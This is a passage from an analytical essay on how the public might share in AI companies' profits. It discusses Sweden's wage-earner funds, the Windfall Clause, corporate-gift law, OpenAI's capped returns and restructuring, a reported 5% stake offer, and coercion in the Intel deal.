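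Britain never repeated the 1997 tax on those companies' early profits, but it did return to windfall taxes. In May 2022 a Conservative government put an extra 25% tax on the profits of oil and gas producers, planning to end it by the close of 2025. Conservative and Labour governments later raised the rate, eventually to 38%, and postponed the end to 2030. An investor could reasonably conclude that calling a tax temporary gives less assurance than a good reason why it can't happen again.

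### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden came closer to what Sanders proposes. In the mid-1970s Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the country's main trade union confederation, proposed that large companies issue new shares each year, worth 20% of their profits, to union-controlled funds. The unions had been asking for equal pay for the same work at every company, so the most profitable companies paid lower wages than they could afford. Meidner wanted workers to share the resulting gains.

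Meidner's plan used new shares, as the Sanders bill does, but would have worked much more slowly. If a company's annual profit were 10% of its value, the funds would receive new shares worth 2% of the company each year and would own half of it after about 35 years. Investors would have had decades to adjust, and they would have known from the start that they were going to lose control.

Business owners fought the plan, and in October 1983 tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm. Parliament passed a far weaker version that December. Companies paid a 20% tax on profits above a threshold and a small charge on wages, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares on the stock market. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and the payments stopped after 1990. The funds ended up with only a few per cent of Swedish listed shares, far short of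 the control Meidner had wanted.

A centre-right government took office in 1991 and dissolved the funds the following year. The funds held about 22 billion kronor, much of which went to new foundations for scientific research. Swedish share prices had risen strongly during the 1980s, so the funds evidently didn't drive investors away. But this is weak evidence of how investors would respond to a 50% levy, because the funds were so small and bought their shares from willing sellers.

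The Swedish case also suggests that the public may find a government's promises as hard to rely on as investors do. The owners never had a legal veto over the funds, yet their opposition helped to shrink the plan, and a later majority abolished what was left. Congress could just as lawfully close an American fund and sell the shares back to private investors. Swedish workers had received no individual payments from their funds, so few lost anything noticeable. A yearly payment of $1,000 to every American would give voters a stronger reason to keep the fund open.

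## When owners do agree: windfall clauses, profit caps and donated shares

The legal disputes over an equity levy arise because the owners don't want to pay. If they agree to share their gains, no court has to decide whether the government has taken their property, and even Nozick would not object. OpenAI tried one such agreement, a cap on its investors' returns, but has since ended it. It has also discussed giving shares to the public.

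### How a windfall clause would work

*The Windfall Clause*, the 2020 proposal by O'Keefe and others, bases a firm's payments on its annual pre-tax profit as a share of the world's annual economic output. The rates rise in brackets, as in an income tax, and each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket.

| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the firm gives away |
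| --- | --- |
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a firm makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1% of the next $2.412 trillion and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it would owe $488 billion, slightly under 10% of its profit.

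These thresholds are so high that in 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco reached the second bracket. Apple's profit that year was about 0.06% of world output. The example firm, worth $3 trillion, might make $150 billion a year. With world output now about $120 trillion, it would owe 1% of the $30 billion above the first threshold, or only $300 million a year. The 20% rate would apply only to annual profit above $1.2 trillion. O'Keefe and his co-authors offer the schedule only as an illustration, and think a clause based on a firm's stock market value also looks promising.

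The firm would sign a contract with a distributor, an organisation that would receive the money and pass it on. The distributor could be a fund with managers from different countries. They would pay for the projects that do most for people's wellbeing, and no manager could approve grants that mainly benefit their own country. In the United States, usually only a state attorney general can sue the managers of a charity that misuses its money, so the fund's rules might give an outside group the right to sue as well.

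An American court would probably treat the firm's promise as binding. The distributor could promise something in return, such as publicising the firm's donations, which would make the agreement an ordinary contract. Courts also enforce some promises to charities that gave nothing in return.

### What the promise costs

Promising to share a windfall costs a firm little while the windfall is unlikely and far away. *The Windfall Clause* gives the example of a firm that in 2019 had a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year forever. Discounted by 10% a year, those payments were worth $65 billion in 2019, and the 1% chance of owing them made the promise's expected cost $649 million. The drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away $414 million that year, also in 2010 dollars.

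This comparison is unfair to Gilead because it sets one year of its donations against the entire cost of the promise. But the discounting method slightly understates that cost. It multiplies by 0.9 for each year of delay, while the usual method divides by 1.1 and gives about $1.1 billion.

Firms that signed now might be promising far more. If the same profits were five years away instead of 41, the original method would put the cost of the promise at about $29 billion for a firm with a 1% chance of earning them and about $290 billion for one with a 10% chance. Firms therefore have less reason to sign as their prospects improve, so a signature is some evidence that a firm doesn't expect to become enormously rich soon.

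A firm that signs must also compete for investment with rivals that haven't. Investors choosing between two equally promising firms would prefer the one that could keep all its profit, so the firm that signed might fall behind. *The Windfall Clause* suggests letting the firm pay the distributor in shares and sell new investors a different class of shares with a prior claim on windfall profits. But the firm could leave the distributor with very little by selling enough of the new class.

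### Whose consent the company needs

A company's directors can usually make such a promise without asking its shareholders. American law used to give directors less freedom. In 1867 a New Jersey court held that a railway could not extend its line over one shareholder's objection, because such a large change of purpose required unanimous consent. Courts at that time also allowed companies to give money away only if the company would benefit.

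The Supreme Court of New Jersey took a much broader view in *A.P. Smith Mfg. Co. v. Barlow* (1953). The company's directors had decided to give $1,500 to Princeton University, and some shareholders objected. The company's president said such gifts earned goodwill and helped provide trained staff. The court upheld the gift, noting that it was modest and did not go to a pet charity of the directors. State law required a shareholder vote only if a gift exceeded 1% of the company's capital and surplus, roughly its assets minus its debts.

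The shareholders also complained that New Jersey had passed this law long after the company was founded in 1896. The court replied that since 1846 the state had reserved the right to change company charters. Delaware, the legal home of many large American companies, reserves a similar right. Anyone who buys shares in a Delaware AI company therefore accepts that the rules on what directors may give away can change.

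Delaware's courts require corporate gifts to be reasonable. In 1967 Girard Henderson had a company he controlled give shares worth about $528,000 to a foundation that wanted to set up a camp for poor boys. A minority shareholder, a company created by Henderson's ex-wife, sued. The court allowed the gift. Lexplug's *Theodora Holding Corporation v. Henderson* explains that the court used the limit on tax deductions for charity as a guide to what was reasonable. The gift was less than 3% of the company's income that year, which Quimbee's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson* gives as $19.1 million. In a later case, the two sides disagreed about whether a gift to a museum was 7% or as much as 17% of a company's income, and the court allowed the gift without deciding which figure was right. O'Keefe said in a 2019 talk that shareholders had challenged corporate gifts in seven cases and that courts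 had upheld the gift in all of them.

Directors face more legal risk if they openly put other aims ahead of their shareholders' interests. eBay owned a minority of craigslist, a mostly free classified ads website that its founder and its chief executive wanted to keep running as a community service. As directors, they adopted a "poison pill" that would have let other shareholders buy new shares cheaply if eBay increased its stake. The Delaware Court of Chancery cancelled it in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (2010). Brady (2010), in *Court of Chancery Rescinds craigslist's Poison Pill and Right of First Refusal*, explains that the directors had breached their duties to eBay, although the court let them keep a change that made the board harder to replace. In a passage quoted at the start of *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017), the judge wrote that directors who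 choose a for-profit company must promote its value for the benefit of its stockholders.

The craigslist ruling doesn't stop a board from signing a windfall clause, but the directors should be able to explain how the company will benefit, for example by recruiting better engineers. Courts give them considerable freedom in this by letting them decide what counts as the long term, according to Open Casebook's *Theodora Holding Corp. v. Henderson*. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' financial interests.

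A payment of $488 billion is very different from $1,500 for Princeton, but *The Windfall Clause* argues that courts should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors make it. In 2005 Facebook, recently valued at $100 million, gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares. He later made over $5.3 billion from them, but they were reasonable pay when Facebook granted them. The comparison is fair on timing, but Facebook got Zuckerberg's work in return for the options, while the benefit from a windfall clause is harder to identify.

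An investor may therefore never have agreed to a promise her company made. Suppose a board votes five to four to sign a windfall clause, and a pension fund with 2% of the shares thinks this is a mistake. The fund can try to replace the directors, but it will fail if the founders hold most of the votes. It can sell its shares, but the promise may already have lowered their price. It can also sue, though Delaware courts would probably reject a claim brought more than three years after the signing, even if the fund hadn't known about the promise.

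People who buy shares after the directors sign the promise buy them with the promise attached. Before the example firm succeeds, a promise to give away 5% of its value costs $15 billion on average, so informed buyers will pay that much less for the whole company. The cost therefore falls on whoever owned the shares when the directors signed. Later buyers have also consented more clearly than the original investors, who put up their money without knowing that the directors would give away part of the proceeds.

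### If the firm breaks its promise

Once a firm had earned its windfall, the distributor could sue for the exact amount the schedule required. It would have more trouble with a firm that got out of the promise beforehand, for example by selling its best AI system to a company that had never signed.

*The Windfall Clause* argues that such a sale would rarely make sense, because the price would count towards the seller's profit. But under the illustrative brackets, the timing of the sale could matter a great deal. If the firm sold the system for $500 billion before its value was clear, and made no other profit that year, it would owe only $3.8 billion, while the buyer could later make trillions and owe nothing.

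If the sale broke the contract, the distributor could claim for the payments it had lost, but the court would have to estimate how likely they had been. If the payments would have been worth $1 trillion and the true chance of receiving them was 50%, the distributor's expected loss would be $500 billion. A sceptical judge who put the chance at 1% would award $10 billion, and an English court might award nothing if it thought the windfall was merely speculative. A firm that expected such a low award would have a financial incentive to break the contract.

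A court could instead order the firm to keep its promise. English courts usually do this only when money would not make up for the loss, and they won't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith. They might be more willing to enforce a promise of shares, since nobody can buy shares in a private company on the open market. The contract could also appoint a panel of experts to estimate the distributor's loss, but the firm would presumably want sceptics on the panel. *England & Wales & Windfalls* belongs to a project to examine the clause in seven legal systems. Its author shelved the project in 2023.

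A company that earned several per cent of the world's income might also be powerful enough to ignore the courts. O'Keefe called this an unsolved problem that goes well beyond the windfall clause. *The Windfall Clause* suggests making the company pay the distributor's legal fees and giving the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in court.

### OpenAI's capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. To raise more money, it set up a company in 2019 whose investors accepted a cap on their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

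Each investor accepted the cap before investing, which is much clearer consent than shareholders give when their directors sign a windfall clause. But a cap of 100 times is very generous. The example firm ends up worth 30 times its investors' $100 billion, so they would have kept everything. A cap of 20 times would have given the nonprofit $1 trillion. A cap of ten times would have left the investors with $1 trillion, less than the $1.08 trillion they needed to expect, so they would not have invested.

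OpenAI ended the caps on 28 October 2025, when its for-profit company switched to ordinary shares, whose value could rise without limit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. It also got the right to more shares if the price had risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and it kept the power to appoint the company's directors. Microsoft received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

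Whether this left the nonprofit worse off depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps would have let investors and employees take the first $1 trillion of the company's value.

| Value of the company | Nonprofit's share with the caps | Nonprofit's share with 26% of the shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $351 billion |
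| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |

Leaving aside the right to extra shares, the nonprofit does better with a fixed percentage than under the profit caps if the company is moderately successful, but much worse if it is spectacularly successful, which is the situation OpenAI designed the caps for.

The investors had little reason to refuse, since they could now receive more, and some had pressed for the change. The Japanese investor SoftBank had planned to put in up to $40 billion, but could have cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised by the end of 2025. The nonprofit's consent mattered most, because it was giving up its claim to everything above the caps. Its board agreed, but that board also controlled the company, which wanted the new investment. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities in their states, allowed the change after obtaining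 promises about safety and governance.

Most people had no say in OpenAI's restructuring, although its nonprofit exists to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI appointed a commission to consult community groups about the nonprofit's future work, and a coalition of Californian charities urged their attorney general to protect its assets, but neither the commission nor the coalition could block the restructuring. Voters in California and Delaware could at least elect their attorneys general, but people elsewhere had no vote for either office.

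If the owners' consent were all that mattered, investors and directors could promise money to the public and later cancel the promise. A windfall clause would offer more protection because the distributor would have its own contract with the firm and could refuse to release the firm from it. The distributor's independence would therefore matter as much as the original promise.

### The proposal to give away 5%

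OpenAI appears to have been discussing another way to share its gains before it removed the caps. In July 2026 Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* described more than a year of talks with White House officials about donating 1% to 5% of the company to a public wealth fund. The fund would rely on donated shares instead of taxpayers' money. Altman also suggested that the other leading AI companies each give 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The talks were at an early stage and political pressure on OpenAI was growing, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

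OpenAI can only give away its own shares, so Google, Meta and Anthropic would each have to decide whether to give theirs. OpenAI's owners might be reluctant to give up 5% if their rivals gave nothing. Each company could promise to give only if the others did, like the taxpayers in Foster's example. If Congress made the reluctant companies join, the plan would become a small equity levy and raise the same questions about takings as a 50% levy.

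A gift would probably take the form of new shares, so all existing owners would bear part of the cost. At OpenAI's March valuation, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion. If the OpenAI Foundation, a charity meant to benefit all of humanity, still owned 26% of the company, it would contribute about $11 billion of that to a fund for Americans.

The gift would also be far larger than those in the court cases, and its cost would be certain, unlike that of a windfall clause. Companies may now deduct gifts of up to 10% of their taxable income, but by that guide OpenAI could give nothing in a year when it made a loss. Its directors would have to persuade a court that the company would get something valuable in return for $42.6 billion.

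### Offers, threats and Intel

Owners' agreement is little evidence that they consented freely if they were afraid to refuse. Philosophers usually explain this by distinguishing offers from threats. Turning down a threat leaves you worse off than if it had never been made, while turning down an offer does not. A shopkeeper who will sell you a coat for $100 is making an offer, while a robber who will shoot you unless you hand over $100 is making a threat.

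It is hard to say what would have happened otherwise. In "Coercion" (1969), Nozick discussed a slave whose owner beats him every day. One day the owner says he will skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The slave expects to be beaten, so by that standard this is an offer, but it is a threat compared with how anyone has a right to be treated.

Intel's agreement with the US government is hard to classify for the same reason. On 7 August 2025 President Trump demanded the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, over his ties to Chinese companies. They met four days later. On 22 August Intel agreed to give the government about 10% of its shares in return for $8.9 billion in grants it had already been awarded. Trump said Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

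The government paid $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, for Intel shares worth about $10.7 billion at the market price of $24.80. If Intel already had a right to the grants, that money was already Intel's, and the government was threatening to keep it. If the government was still free to withhold the grants, it was making an offer that Intel could have refused. In either case, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim earlier grants and to share in some of the company's profits. But Trump had demanded Tan's resignation, so Tan had his own job to protect while he negotiated for Intel's shareholders. That makes it hard to regard the deal as an ordinary sale, even if the government was only making an offer.

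AI firms depend on the government too. They need data-centre permits, export licences and, in many cases, public contracts. An official who wants a company's shares doesn't have to make a threat if the company already fears that refusing will delay its permits.

American law gives owners some protection against such pressure. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), the commission would let a couple replace their small beach house with a bigger one only if they let the public walk across their beach. The Supreme Court ruled that the state had to pay for this access, because it would not address any problem caused by the new house. By the same reasoning, a government should not demand 5% of an AI company in return for a permit to build a data centre, since the shares would not reduce the centre's noise or use of water. But the ruling concerned land-use permits and may not cover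 export licences or contracts, and it helps only companies that are willing to sue the government.

A warning that Congress may pass a tax is a different kind of pressure. *The Windfall Clause* says that firms might sign partly because they would otherwise face demands for taxes or nationalisation. Suppose the owners of the example firm see a 10% chance of a 50% levy. The expected cost to them is $150 billion, the same as giving away 5% of the shares. If the gift removed a risk with a higher expected cost, they would gain by making it.

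Anyone who thinks Congress has a right to impose the levy can regard the gift as ordinary bargaining, like settling a lawsuit. Nozick thought such taxes violate people's rights, so he would compare the gift to handing over a wallet to avoid being shot. We can't decide whether the owners gave freely without deciding whether the state had a right to tax them. So the gift can't settle the argument about tax, even though its main appeal is that it seems to avoid that argument.

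### What the owners may get in return

Bearer-Friend and Polcz object that companies can use voluntary deals to buy favours, such as lighter regulation or help against their rivals.

*OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) also raises the possibility of regulatory conflicts. If a safety rule would reduce OpenAI's value by $100 billion, a government with 5% of the shares would lose $5 billion by adopting it. This conflict is not a reason to prefer a compulsory levy, because a government with 50% of the shares would lose $50 billion. The danger specific to a gift is that the owners can decide when to make it and what to ask for beforehand.

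Company law adds to this danger because directors defend a gift by showing that the company will benefit from it. That is harmless if the benefit is a happier workforce. But if OpenAI's directors defended a $42.6 billion gift of shares by telling shareholders that the government would go easier on the company, that would be a good reason for the public to refuse the gift.

Voluntary deals nevertheless avoid legal objections that a levy might face. Owners who give their property away can't demand compensation for a taking, and a gift isn't a tax that Congress might have to divide among the states by population. Deals can also be quick. A board can approve a gift in weeks, while the Sanders bill hasn't advanced since it was referred to a Senate committee. The shorter 2019 version of *The Windfall Clause* argues that the clause's supporters need to persuade only individual firms, not a political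 majority.

Governments could keep much of this advantage and still make favours harder to buy by publishing the terms, taking non-voting shares, and putting them in an independent fund that has no contact with the company's regulators. Congress would still have to approve any payments to the public. If legislators voted on the terms before the government accepted the shares, the process would take longer, but they could ask what the company expected in return.

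### Who decides how much

If sharing requires the owners' consent, the people who have gained most from AI decide how much everyone else receives. They will give only what they think is worth giving, whether out of generosity or in return for goodwill, better staff or a lower risk of tax. A selfish owner will give no more than those benefits are worth, however much a displaced translator needs. The translator can make a larger gift worthwhile by voting for higher taxes, but only if the state may tax without the owners' consent.

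Even the top of OpenAI's range, 5%, was worth only about $125 for each American. If a public fund paid out 5% of its value each year, as the Sanders bill would allow, each person would receive about $6 a year.

*The Windfall Clause* describes an earlier attempt to share a windfall, in the Belgian Congo. The mining company Union Minière had made huge profits from uranium during the development of the atomic bomb and was worried about criticism and nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to the size of the profits. The Congolese had no say in the amount offered or the decision to refuse it.

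A promise made early enough partly answers this objection, because founders can afford to promise more. O'Keefe and his co-authors also want the public to have a voice in how the money is spent, but the firm would still have to agree to the rates. They accept that a tax may be more legitimate than a private promise, and they don't want the clause to prevent such a tax.

A legislature can therefore treat a gift as a minimum. If OpenAI gave the public 5% and Congress decided 20% was fair, Congress could accept the shares and collect the rest in tax. Only someone who thinks every owner has a veto would have to accept 5% as the limit.
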